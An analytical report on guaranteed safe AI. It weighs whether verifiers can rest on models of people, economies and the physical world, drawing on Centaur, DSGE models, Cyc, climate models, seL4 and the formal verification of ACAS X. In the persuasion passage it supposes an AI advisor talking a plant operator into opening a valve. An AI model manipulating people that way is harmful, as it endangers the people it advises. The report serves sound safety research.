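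Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on the same data. When they hid what participants had seen and what feedback they had received, leaving only their past choices, the models lost 76 percent of the information they had learned and did worse than chance. Size hardly mattered for new participants in familiar experiments, where a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur. In unfamiliar experiments, larger models were clearly better, as Sutton would expect.

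Predicting the next choice is also easier than simulating a person. Suppose option 1 usually pays off for the first 50 rounds and option 2 afterwards. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right most of the time, because people switch only occasionally. But if the same model has to play by itself, it will never switch. When Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play such a game using its own earlier choices, it adapted only weakly after the change, and in some runs not at all. Binz and colleagues had reported realistic simulations in three other tasks. In one of these, people explore more when they have more rounds left, but Namazova and colleagues found no such effect in Centaur's play.

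This weakness matters for safety because a verifier has to assess a plan before anyone carries it out, when there are no real responses to condition on. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) raises another problem, which is that Centaur could learn that memories become easier to recall as time passes if the data contained that pattern, though no serious theory of memory allows it. A proof needs a model that rules out some behaviour, as a theory does.

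Some hand-designed structure has since proved useful again. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) presents CORE, a model with only 452,608 parameters. Its structure is based on established principles, such as that people learn from surprises and that forgetting depends on context, and its parameters were learned from 7 million choices. CORE predicted choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies. Centaur's training set was earlier and smaller, so it probably lacked some of these studies, but CORE also beat an ordinary transformer of similar design in all 62. It reproduced 50 of 67 effects from the original experiments and did worst on tasks involving language and social judgement, where people draw on knowledge from outside the laboratory.

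CORE shows that built-in knowledge can still improve a learned model of people, but it does not provide a verifiable model. Binz and Schulz write that its "principles are interpretable, but its computations are not".

For a narrow task, a fully readable model can be just as accurate. In one experiment that Binz and colleagues examined, people chose between two products rated by four experts, some more reliable than others. A language model generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Among the choices that Centaur predicted but this rule did not, the researchers found that people sometimes sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. They replaced the rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, which matched Centaur's accuracy.

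### Models of the economy

Economists have far less data about whole economies. Many of them use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which derive the behaviour of an economy from assumptions about what households and firms want. McDonald and Shalizi (2022), in *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*, examine a standard example, which Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters published in 2007. An economist builds such a model in four steps:

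1. Assume that households and firms choose the best plan for the future, given what they know and the limits they face.
2. Derive the equations that the best plan must satisfy.
3. Simplify these equations so that they describe small movements around the economy's normal path.
4. Fit the remaining unknown numbers to data.

The third step leads to an equation of the form

zₜ = d + T zₜ₋₁ + H εₜ

where zₜ is the state of the economy in quarter t and εₜ contains random shocks. The economist does not choose d, T and H freely, because they depend on parameters that describe tastes, technology and policy.

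McDonald and Shalizi fitted 36 parameters to 251 quarters of prepared data on seven series, including inflation, investment and hours worked. They take it as established that DSGE models forecast badly and that vector autoregressions do much better. A vector autoregression predicts each series from recent values of all of them, without a theory of what people want.

To test whether more data would help, McDonald and Shalizi then generated artificial data from the Smets-Wouters model, so that its assumptions were exactly true, and tried to recover the parameters. Even with 275 years of data, the estimates and forecasts remained poor. They conclude that reliable estimates would take thousands of years of data from an economy whose basic structure never changed.

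In another test, they swapped the series, for example by giving the model hours worked labelled as investment. The fit often got only slightly worse, and for a large share of the swaps it improved, even on data not used to estimate the model. A model that had captured how investment works should have fit the swapped data much worse.

Other evidence is more favorable to DSGE models. *Information Content of DSGE Forecasts* (2018) reports that their forecasts of real GDP contained information missing from forecasts based only on past values, though the reverse was true for prices. The shortage of data also limits learned models. *Improving Macroeconomic Model Validity and Forecasting Performance with Pooled Country Data* (2022) reports that combining data from 50 countries to ease this shortage helped complex models most. So the objection's first premise may hold for economies too, but only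 with enough data, which is hard to get.

### The Lucas critique

Economists also have a reason to distrust models that forecast well. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that a pattern in past data can disappear when a government acts on it, because people change their behaviour in response to the policy.

Suppose unemployment depends on whether inflation is higher than people expected:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

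The central bank has long kept inflation close to 2 percent, so people expect 2 percent. The data then follow a simpler pattern:

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

A statistical model would find this pattern and forecast unemployment correctly for years. It would also predict that raising inflation to 6 percent would cut unemployment to 3 percent. But if the bank raised inflation to 6 percent and kept it there, people would come to expect it, and unemployment would return to 5 percent. A neural network trained on the same years could make the same mistake, however large it was. A structural model that included expectations would correctly predict the return to 5 percent.

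This is the main reason economists keep structural models despite their poor forecasts. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, for example, has one for policy analysis. McDonald and Shalizi reject this defence, arguing that a model that correctly described causes should also forecast well when policy stays the same. Vector autoregressions forecast better under the same central banks, so the structural models' poor forecasts can't be due only to central banks counteracting whatever a good model could foresee, which would leave only surprises.

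Lucas's argument therefore limits what we can conclude from a learned model's accuracy, but it doesn't show that existing structural models are right. It applies to AI safety because people respond to the deployment of an AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely. If other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, that record may no longer predict how safe the car will be. Epidemic models, some of which AI systems now write, have the same problem because people may stay home when they hear that cases are rising.

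### Allowing for everything a person might do

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. Such a model, they note, would itself be an artificial general intelligence. This is why they would have the verifier check a policy against a whole set of possible behaviours, an approach they call nondeterminism. If H is that set, the verifier must prove that

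P(harm | policy, h) ≤ δ for every behaviour h in H

where δ is the largest acceptable risk.

This works well for a car that must not hit pedestrians. Suppose the car travels at 10 metres per second. It takes up to half a second to react, including the wait until its next safety check, and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it stops within 2.5 seconds and 15 metres. The pedestrian model has only one rule, that nobody moves faster than 3 metres per second, a jogging pace. In 2.5 seconds, a pedestrian can cover at most 7.5 metres. So if everyone is more than 7.5 metres from the strip of road the car needs to stop, nobody can enter that strip before the car has stopped. The car can drive on while this condition holds and brake as soon as a check finds that it doesn't.

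The proof covers pedestrians who are drunk, distracted or about to turn around, and it needs no theory of what they are thinking. It is also useful, because the car can get past people by slowing down. At 5 metres per second, for example, the required distance falls to 4.5 metres. But the rule is unsound for anyone who sprints. If the modeller raised the limit on pedestrian speed to 12.5 metres per second, which is faster than anyone has ever run, the required distance at the car's original speed would grow to about 31 metres, and the car could hardly drive in a city.

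Persuasion has no known limit comparable to a top speed. Suppose an AI system advises an operator at a chemical plant, and the specification is that the operator must not open a certain valve while the pressure is high. Nobody knows what a very persuasive system could talk the operator into, so a cautious modeller includes every possible response to every message in H. H then contains an operator who opens the valve after reading "good morning". If the modeller assumes that the operator never opens the valve unprompted, the only policy guaranteed to meet the specification is to send no messages, which makes the guarantee vacuous.

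To make it useful, someone would have to remove the responses that could never happen, which requires a reliable limit on how messages can affect people. Centaur cannot provide one, because it only estimates how likely each response is, and nobody has bounded its errors on messages unlike those in its training data. The plant's engineers could instead install a mechanical lock that keeps the valve shut at high pressure, so that the proof would hold whatever the operator believed.

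### Leaving people out of the model

Nora Ammann accepts that guaranteed safe AI is a poor fit for some problems involving people. She does not consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety. She also excludes problems that depend on what individuals do, unless their differences average out in a large group. Her examples of suitable uses include electrical grids and supply chains.

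Electricity demand shows how averaging helps. Suppose a million homes each use 1 kilowatt on average, typically varying by 1 kilowatt. If they vary independently, total demand averages 1,000 megawatts and typically varies by only 1 megawatt. But if all the homes follow the same AI system's advice about when to charge their cars, they no longer vary independently, and demand could swing by hundreds of megawatts. A model of the grid would have to allow for this.

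Ammann would also limit what a powerful AI system can communicate. If a proof shows that a problem has only one correct solution, the system can either give that solution or decline to answer. This leaves it almost no room to choose words that manipulate the reader.

In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) argues that a world model must include the social world if it is to block harmful outputs from systems such as chatbots, because much of the harm they could do is social. He thinks this will require advances in science. A physical theory usually has a clear domain, explains a lot of data with few assumptions and makes definite predictions, while theories of society generally lack all three properties. Worden's partial answer is to include many theories in the model and divide the weight among them according to how likely each is to be right. If half the weight is on theories that put the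 chance of harm at 0.01 percent and half on theories that put it at 5 percent, the average is about 2.5 percent, and a guardrail with a limit of 1 percent would block the action. Worden acknowledges that such uncertainty would make the guardrail more conservative, so this approach can also become vacuous.

One of Worden's own examples supports Ammann's narrower approach. A steam locomotive was complicated, but its engineers did not have to consider what it would do in streets or fields, because it ran on rails. Engineers could restrict an AI system similarly, for example by letting it schedule power stations but not talk to their staff. This restriction would rule out chatbots, personal assistants and other systems built mainly to talk to people.

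## What large hand-built models cost: Cyc, climate models and the seL4 proof

An AI system that schedules power stations needs a much smaller safety model than one that talks to people. Size matters because people have to write, check and maintain everything in a hand-built model, and their time, unlike computation, has not become cheaper. The common-sense database Cyc, climate models and the proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel give an idea of how much work this takes.

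### Cyc: thirty million rules

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give computers the knowledge that writers assume every reader has. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples. A person has to be awake to eat. A person can usually see other people's noses but not their hearts. Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

Lenat's team wrote the rules in a formal language based on logic. In simplified form, the first example is

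Eating(x, t) → Awake(x, t) for every person x and time t

Most of Cyc's rules hold only by default. The rule that you can see people's noses but not their hearts fails for a surgeon during an operation and for anyone in total darkness, so the team assigned each rule to the contexts in which it was true. At first they also gave each rule a number for how certain it was. This became unmanageable with dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, so they had the program compare arguments for and against a conclusion instead.

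General rules saved Cyc's team a lot of writing. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, and writing a separate rule for every pair, such as "surgeons are rarely masons", would have taken about a million rules. The team instead wrote one rule that occupations are mostly unrelated, plus about a thousand more such as "surgeons are doctors".

Lenat meant the handwork to be temporary. Once Cyc had about a million rules, it was supposed to know enough to learn the rest by reading. It reached that number by 1995, after about 100 person-years, and Lenat had high hopes for the next ten years, but people kept writing rules. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million over 40 years. An obituary, *Douglas B. Lenat*, gives more than 25 million rules.

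If a person-year is 2,000 hours, each rule took about 12 minutes of paid time up to 1995 and eight to ten minutes after that, including the work on Cyc's software. The time per rule should have fallen much further if Cyc had learned to read.

Cyc did find customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how it was used to choose patients for medical studies and look for insider trading. In one case, an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, so Cyc inferred that they knew each other and flagged a possible insider deal. But for each new application, staff still had to interview experts and enter what they learned.

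People disagree about why Cyc fell short of its original goal. Its developers blamed its inability to translate ordinary English into its formal language reliably enough to read by itself. Liu thinks the company's secrecy and insularity made matters worse, and finds no evidence that Cyc ever had general intelligence. Marcus defends the goal in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, arguing that someone still has to get machines to represent and reason about common sense, even if they don't use Cyc.

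Sutton's explanation would be that hand-written rules could not make use of growing computation. One of Lenat's examples supports this. Readers know that "they" means the police in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", but Lenat wrote that statistics could not settle such questions. Language models trained on large amounts of text now answer them routinely, so the objection's first premise looks right for common sense.

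Cyc would also have been a poor model for a verifier, even if Lenat's plan had worked. A rule that holds only by default can fail in the unusual case that causes an accident. Lenat also gave up complete inference to make the language more expressive and the program faster. Cyc could therefore fail to derive a consequence of its rules, and a safety check built on it could miss a danger.

### Climate models: millions of lines

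Climate models use the same kind of physics as weather forecasts, but they cover decades or centuries and also simulate slower processes, such as changes in the deep ocean and ice. Alexander and Easterbrook (2015), in *The software architecture of climate models*, examined eight of them and describe such models as having hundreds of thousands of lines of code, written over years or decades. More recently, García-Rodríguez, Rodeiro-Iglesias and Añel, in *Code accessibility and code quality across phases of the models*, report that many have millions of lines, and that developers extend the old code because rewriting it would be too much work. The international project that compares these models began in 1995 and is now in its seventh phase, so there is a new generation of models about every five years.

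Software engineers have a standard formula, COCOMO, for estimating the effort of writing a program. For ordinary software it gives

person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines)^1.05

For a million lines, this comes to about 280 person-years, or $28 million at Cyc's average of $100,000 per person-year. That is only a rough guide to the cost of programming a climate model, and it leaves out the research behind the equations.

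Connecting the parts is much of the difficulty. A warmer ocean puts more water vapour into the air, which can form clouds that shade the ocean and the sea ice. The atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice alone make six pairs that might exchange heat or water. In two of the American models that Alexander and Easterbrook studied, each part connects only to a central program called a coupler, which makes parts easier to replace but makes the coupler hard to write. The three European models put land inside the atmosphere program and sea ice inside the ocean program, so the coupler has to connect only two parts. Alexander and Easterbrook write that "nature itself isn't modular", so neither design removes the interactions.

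Scientists also have to tune each model. Its cloud formulas contain numbers that nobody can measure directly, such as how quickly cloud droplets merge into rain. Scientists pick plausible values, run the model, compare the results with observations and adjust the values. They often tune the model to match the Earth's energy balance. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, so an error of 1 percent in that figure is about as large as the warming effect of all the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air. Because clouds also affect rain, wind and sea ice, a change that corrects one result can make another less accurate.

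The people who work on a climate model hold much of the knowledge about it. Alexander and Easterbrook found that design decisions had built on one another for so long that nobody could analyse them separately, and that each laboratory had a deep understanding of its own model that it had never written down. When people leave, the laboratory loses some of that understanding. Code can be lost too. García-Rodríguez and colleagues tried to obtain 262 models from the comparison project's first six phases and got only 59, with none from the first two phases because nobody had preserved the code.

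### seL4: fifty lines of proof for each line of code

seL4 is a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. A mistake in it can damage anything else on the computer. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe how a team in Sydney proved that it was correct. The kernel has somewhat under 10,000 lines of code, and by 2014 its proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines.

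The team began with a formal specification of what the kernel should do. They also wrote a detailed design as a working program in Haskell, then rewrote it by hand in C so that it would run faster. They proved that the design does only what the specification allows, and that the C code does only what the design allows. A program called Isabelle checked every step of both proofs.

The effort went into deciding what the kernel should do (knowledge), writing it down in the required language (typing), and establishing that the result was right (audit).

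| Work | Person-years | Mainly |
|---|---|---|
| Design, in Haskell | 2 | knowledge |
| Rewriting in C | 0.2 | typing |
| Formal specifications | 0.5 | knowledge |
| Proof that the design meets the specification | 8 | audit |
| Proof that the C code matches the design | 3 | audit |
| Proof tools and libraries | 9 | audit |

Typing made up less than 1 percent of the total, and audit almost 90 percent. The audit was worth doing, because the proof uncovered 144 defects in the C code beyond the 16 that ordinary use and testing had found before that part of the proof began. Many were simple mistakes such as typos, and some could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure.

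The total came to $362 per line of code. Trustworthy Systems, the group that looks after seL4, compares this kind of cost with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for conventional certification, which gives less assurance. According to *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), seL4 cost only two to three times as much as a similar kernel without any proof. Klein and colleagues estimate that, with the tools now available, a new kernel of the same size would take 8 person-years, or $127 per line, including the proof.

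The seL4 figures come from an unusually favourable case. People defined the meaning of the C language, as they did the rules of chess, so the team did not have to discover it by experiment. The proof mostly relies on assumptions for the physical parts of the system. It assumes that the processor works as described, that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, and that the start-up code and a few hand-written machine instructions contain no mistakes. In 2014 the proof covered only certain ARM processors, and the version of the kernel for Intel chips was unverified.

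### Proving it again after a change

Whenever developers change the seL4 kernel, they have to repair the parts of the proof that no longer hold. Klein and colleagues recorded how long these repairs took.

| Change | Time to make it | Time to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Small local speed-up | about a day | 2 to 3 days |
| New call that combines existing ones | a day | about a week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |

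One change to seL4 affected less than 5 percent of the code, but repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17 percent of the original proof effort. The developers added a permission that a program could use once to reply to a message, after which the kernel deleted it. Until then, the kernel had created and deleted permissions only under carefully controlled conditions, and many parts of the proof relied on this.

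Most of the seL4 proof concerns invariants, statements that must stay true whatever the kernel does. Finding and proving them took 80 percent of the effort in the first proof step. A new invariant has to hold for every operation, and a new operation has to preserve every invariant. The effort a change takes therefore depends less on its length than on how many other parts rely on what it changes.

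A good specification can also reduce the effort needed for later proofs. Once the team had proved that the code followed the specification, they could prove some further properties by reasoning about the specification alone. One of these was integrity, which means that a program cannot change data it has no permission to change. Proving it took just over seven person-months, about a tenth of the effort the team thought a proof directly on the code would have taken.

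A world model would also need repairs when the world changed, whereas seL4's code changes only when its developers change it. In 1984, someone who answered a telephone was almost certainly indoors or in a phone booth. A rule to that effect would be wrong today, and someone would have to notice the error, correct it and recheck every conclusion that relied on it.

### A system ten times larger

Suppose a team wants to build and verify a system of about 87,000 lines of code, ten times as many as seL4. The following figures are illustrative and not a forecast. They are based on the estimate of 8 person-years for repeating seL4 and three different assumptions about how effort grows with code size.

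| How cost grows | Person-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 80 | $11 million |
| With size to the power 1.2 | 127 | $18 million |
| With the square of size | 800 | $110 million |

Proportional growth would be realistic if the system consisted of ten separate parts that hardly affected one another. The power 1.2 comes from COCOMO's version for software that has to work closely with hardware. The square would apply if the larger system had ten times as many invariants and operations, and the team had to check each invariant against each operation.

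A designer can influence which row applies by keeping the parts separate. That is easier in a kernel, where the designer decides which parts may interact, than in a model of the climate or an economy.

### The Large Hadron Collider comparison

*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, by Kolly and Segerie, explains an early and extremely ambitious version of guaranteed safe AI by David Dalrymple, known online as davidad. Under the plan, AI systems close to human ability would turn scientific knowledge into a formal model of the world at many scales, and people would check the model line by line. Dalrymple agreed that this would be one of the most significant science projects in history, but believed it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

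Kolly and Segerie give some reasons to think this is possible. People have already built Microsoft Flight Simulator, and sufficiently capable AI systems could write such programs quickly. They suggest that extracting the important knowledge from two million scientific papers would be only a bit harder. The model would not have to include unsolved physics, because an AI system that passed the check would avoid risky physics experiments. It would need to describe individual molecules only where they mattered, for example if a robot was doing a chemistry experiment.

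The flight simulator is a weak comparison for a safety model. Its makers need the simulated world to look right to a player and can fix mistakes after release. Nobody has to prove that the simulator allows for everything a real aircraft might do.

One commenter under the post found it "very implausible" that a good enough simulation would be as easy as building the collider. The commenter also doubted that anyone could use the plan to build and run a provably safe robot factory, a task that seemed like the minimum for a useful AI system. Another, with years of experience simulating quantum chemistry, disputed that the model could simply include everything from that level upwards. Simulating how atomic nuclei move in a cube of material one nanometre wide can take days on hundreds of processor cores. Sound bounds could replace some of these simulations, but someone would have to derive them.

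The collider cost roughly $5 billion to build. Based on the estimated cost of repeating seL4, that would pay for about 39 million verified lines if cost grew in proportion to size, 10 million if it grew as size to the power 1.2, and 600,000 if it grew as the square of size. Thirty-nine million lines is many times the size of a large climate model, but 600,000 is smaller than some existing climate models. Davidad's estimate therefore depends heavily on how well people could divide the model into separate parts.

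The first commenter understood davidad to want formal verification of everything that runs on computers, which the budget would also have to cover. The Linux kernel alone has tens of millions of lines, so verifying it could use up the whole $5 billion even if the cost grew only in proportion to the number of lines. It would be cheaper to use small kernels such as seL4 and prove that they keep unverified programs away from anything dangerous.

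Money might not be the main obstacle, since 40 years of work on Cyc cost only about 4 percent as much as the collider. AI systems can now do much of the typing and a growing share of the proof-writing, but a proof cannot show that the model matches the world. For an open-ended model, someone would still have to find out which facts were missing and whether each rule held in the situations where the AI system would use it. The first commenter wanted davidad's supporters to test such doubts early by building small prototypes, and expected the prototypes to fail.

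## Aircraft collision avoidance: a simple model that was good enough to verify against

A safety model can stay small if it only has to answer one narrow question. Large passenger aircraft carry a system that detects other aircraft on a collision course and tells the pilot to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has developed a new family of these systems, ACAS X, whose advice comes from a computation too large for anyone to check by reading it. Researchers checked that advice against a much simpler model of two aircraft. This tests the objection's third premise, that a checker cannot tell safe plans from unsafe ones if its model of the world is worse than that of the system it checks.

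### From hand-written rules to a computed table

The older system, TCAS, dates from the 1970s. Its designers wrote rules based on the geometry of the aircraft's paths. Roughly, TCAS estimates how soon two aircraft will be closest to each other. If that is too soon, it compares a climb with a descent and picks the mildest manoeuvre that keeps them far enough apart.

For ACAS X, the designers instead wrote a probabilistic model of how two aircraft may climb, descend or turn, with or without an advisory. They gave a near collision a large penalty and an advisory a small one, because pilots stop trusting a system that interrupts them too often. A computer then found the best advice for each situation by dynamic programming, which starts from situations where the outcome is known and works backwards. The score of advisory a in situation s is

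Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

where R is the immediate penalty, P is the probability that situation s′ comes next, and the last term is the score of the best advisory available there. The sum runs over all possible next situations.

Suppose a near collision scores −1,000 points and an advisory scores −1. If the chance of a near collision is 2 in 1,000 without an advisory and 0.1 in 1,000 with "climb", staying silent scores −2 on average and "climb" scores −1.1, so the system tells the pilot to climb. If the chance without an advisory were only 0.5 in 1,000, staying silent would score −0.5 and the system would give no advisory.

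The scores go into a table. In flight, ACAS X looks up the entries closest to the current situation, interpolates between them and issues the advisory with the best score, sometimes after correcting for factors such as nearby ground. Replacing engineers' handwritten decision rules with computed scores fits Sutton's lesson fairly well. But people still wrote the model used to compute those scores, just as they gave AlphaZero the rules of chess.

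### A second model, written only for checking

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe how they checked the table for the FAA while ACAS X was still in development. They wrote a separate model with these assumptions:

- Both aircraft fly straight at constant horizontal speed, and the other aircraft, called the intruder, also keeps a constant vertical speed.
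- The pilot starts to obey an advisory within a set delay, typically 5 seconds, and then accelerates vertically at g/4 or more until the aircraft reaches the advised rate.
- A near collision occurs if the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. This forbidden zone is shaped like a hockey puck.
- The system knows both aircraft's positions and speeds exactly.

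This model is cruder than the one behind ACAS X, which uses probabilities and allows for turns and for changes in the intruder's vertical speed. But it is more realistic in one respect, because it treats the aircraft's motion as continuous, while the ACAS X computation divides it into steps.

To check the advisory "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", the researchers follow the slowest climb that still obeys it. Every other obedient pilot will be at least as high at every moment. The advisory is therefore safe against an intruder that stays below or to the side of the forbidden zone around that slowest climb:

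|r − ct| > 500 feet or h(t) < n(t) − 100 feet, for every time t

Here r is the current horizontal distance, c is the closing speed, h(t) is the intruder's height and n(t) is the height of the slowest climber. This single condition therefore covers infinitely many flight paths.

The researchers used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that if the aircraft start in a safe position and every new advisory passes the test, no near collision can occur in the model, however often the advice changes. Testing "every time t" for billions of cases would be slow, so they also derived formulas that give the answer directly, and proved that the two versions of the test agree. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reuses this pair to demonstrate a method for carrying a safety proof from one version of a model to another.

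### With 25 seconds to go, and with 8

Suppose both aircraft are level at the same altitude when ACAS X tells one pilot to climb. The pilot responds after 5 seconds and accelerates upwards at 2.45 metres per second squared (g/4) until the aircraft is climbing at 7.6 metres per second, about 1,500 feet per minute. The acceleration takes 3.1 seconds, during which the aircraft gains 11.8 metres.

If the closest approach is 25 seconds away, 16.9 seconds remain for the steady climb:

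11.8 + 7.6 × 16.9 ≈ 140 metres, or 460 feet

If it is only 8 seconds away, the pilot has 3 seconds after the delay and is still accelerating:

½ × 2.45 × 3² ≈ 11 metres, or 36 feet

The first separation is well outside the 100-foot limit and the second is inside it. Under these assumptions, the pilot needs about 10.6 seconds of warning to gain 100 feet. The actual minimum warning is slightly longer, because the aircraft must already be 100 feet apart vertically when they come within 500 feet horizontally. At a closing speed of 200 metres per second, they reach that distance about 0.8 seconds before the closest approach.

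The result depends heavily on what the pilot does before obeying. In the example, the aircraft stays level during the delay, but the researchers' model also lets the pilot move the wrong way.

| Time to closest approach | Pilot's response | Vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 s | level for 5 s, then climbs | 140 m (460 ft) |
| 8 s | level for 5 s, then climbs | 11 m (36 ft) |
| 25 s | level for 20 s, then climbs | 26 m (86 ft) |
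| 25 s | accelerates downwards at g/3 for 3 s, then climbs | 91 m (298 ft) |
| 25 s | accelerates downwards at g/3 for 5 s, then climbs | 6 m (19 ft) |

In the last case, the aircraft takes so long to recover from its descent that it is still slightly below its original altitude after 25 seconds. A model that allows for such a pilot rules out an advisory that would work well for almost any real pilot.

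### Fifteen billion mismatches

The table covers 648,591,384,375 combinations of distance, speed, direction, height and previous advisory. Jeannin and colleagues tested the table's advice for all of them. They counted a mismatch if the advice failed the safety condition but another available advisory would have passed.

Assuming a 3-second delay, they found 15.2 billion mismatches, or 2.3 percent. The other 97.7 percent included situations in which no advisory could pass, like the one with 8 seconds to go, so not all of them were safe. A longer paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), reports the two groups separately. Its check covered only about 196 billion situations with no earlier advisory in force. Depending on the assumptions about the pilot, about 15 billion of these were mismatches and another 10 to 13 billion had no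 advisory that passed.

In one mismatch, the aircraft were 4,000 feet apart and closing at 180 feet per second, so they would pass each other in about 22 seconds. The intruder was 1,200 feet higher and descending at 50 feet per second, while the pilot's own aircraft was climbing at the same rate. If both had carried on, they would have passed with about 1,000 feet between them. ACAS X advised the pilot not to climb. A pilot who obeyed at once would have levelled off 155 feet higher, and the intruder would have passed 67 feet below.

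Much of the trouble came from the table's poor estimates of horizontal timing, which the developers set out to improve. They had independently found a very similar fault by simulation, so such errors could be caught without the proof. But this check went through every entry in the table, while simulations cover only a sample of encounters.

Many other mismatches were false alarms. The model assumed the pilot would follow each advisory forever, but ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory, or none, and issues a stronger one later if necessary. Its engineers told the researchers that the test was too strict to be useful. Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a second condition, which accepts an advisory if a later one can still prevent a near collision. Mismatches fell to between 32 million and 899 million, at most 0.14 percent of the table. This check took about eight days on 480 processor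 cores.

The remaining cases were more worrying. In one of them, both aircraft were descending, with the intruder 300 feet higher and descending faster. ACAS X told the pilot to keep descending, although an immediate instruction to climb would have kept the aircraft apart. The fastest descent it could request later was 2,500 feet per minute, but the intruder was descending at 3,000, so no further advice to descend could have kept them apart.

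The researchers gave such cases to the developers for testing, and the work led to design improvements. They also discussed building the safety condition into ACAS X, either by penalising unsafe advice when computing the table or by replacing unsafe advice in flight. The second option would use the simple model as a permanent check on the optimised system.

Even so, Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification. They proved which advisories are safe in the model but checked ACAS X only at the table's entries. Between entries, interpolation can produce an advisory that is not the best choice at any of the surrounding entries.

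### Neural networks in place of the table

sUAS News' *The New ACAS Xu MOPS DO-386* (2021) describes ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, which can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. An early table for its turn advisories needed more than 2 gigabytes, too much for typical certified aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, which together took up less than 3 megabytes. This saved space but meant that engineers could no longer check the advice entry by entry.

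*Reluplex*, a 2017 paper by Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues, introduced a verifier of the same name for such networks. Each network had 300 units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Checking the two cases separately for every unit would give 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex solves the network's equations as far as it can without deciding which case applies, and considers a unit's two cases separately only when it has to.

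Reluplex proved that none of the 42 networks tested would report that there was no conflict for any intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching fast. For another property, it found an input for which a network gave the wrong kind of advice.

These proofs cover only what the networks output. As with the tank controller, proving something about the outcome (here, that the aircraft miss each other) also requires a model of how they move.

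In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer used a simple model of aircraft motion to verify neural networks modelled on ACAS X. They bounded the networks' outputs, tracked every position the aircraft could then reach, and proved that some of the networks prevent near collisions within set limits on how the aircraft fly. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022), Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran showed that the early ACAS Xu networks could allow collisions even with perfect sensors, immediate compliance with advisories and an intruder that flew straight. Researchers had spent years proving properties of those networks' outputs, but their proofs had not ruled out such collisions.

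*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, published in 2024 by Samuel Teuber, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, uses the same approach as the ACAS X check. They took a safety condition already proved for a simple model of flight and used a verifier to check whether a network always satisfied it. For networks that advise climbs and descents, they proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios and listed the unsafe regions in others. Engineers can therefore write the safety condition once and reuse it after a network replaces the table.

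### Approval in 2026

The FAA approves equipment such as ACAS X through technical standard orders, which set minimum performance. FAA guidance lists one such order for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, and its companion Xo. In February 2026 the agency signed an order on systems that help unmanned aircraft detect and avoid other aircraft, and the FAA (2026) lists this order as its action on the ACAS Xu standard. In June, the FAA (2026) expected its guidance on approving installations to be finished in April 2027 for Xa and Xo and in June 2028 for Xu. The standard for ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters, was still unfinished.

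US airliners do not yet have to carry ACAS X. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people. The airliner's TCAS worked as designed, but altitude limits prevented it from giving the crew instructions on how to manoeuvre, according to *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* says investigators believed that ACAS Xa and Xr could have significantly reduced the risk. The NTSB has recommended requiring ACAS X on both new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS, and studying whether it could give advice at lower altitudes. A House bill would start the process of making ACAS Xa compulsory, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section-by-Section* (2026).

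### When the assumptions fail

The simple model did not cover the Washington collision. Jeannin and colleagues checked the advice in the score table but left out later corrections for nearby ground. Proving that every entry in the table is safe would not prevent a collision at an altitude where the system gives no advice.

The model also leaves out turns, sensor errors, encounters with several intruders, and intruders that respond using their own collision avoidance systems. If the intruder in the 25-second example began climbing at the same time and rate as the pilot's aircraft, the separation would be zero instead of 140 metres. The theorem would still be true because it does not cover this case.

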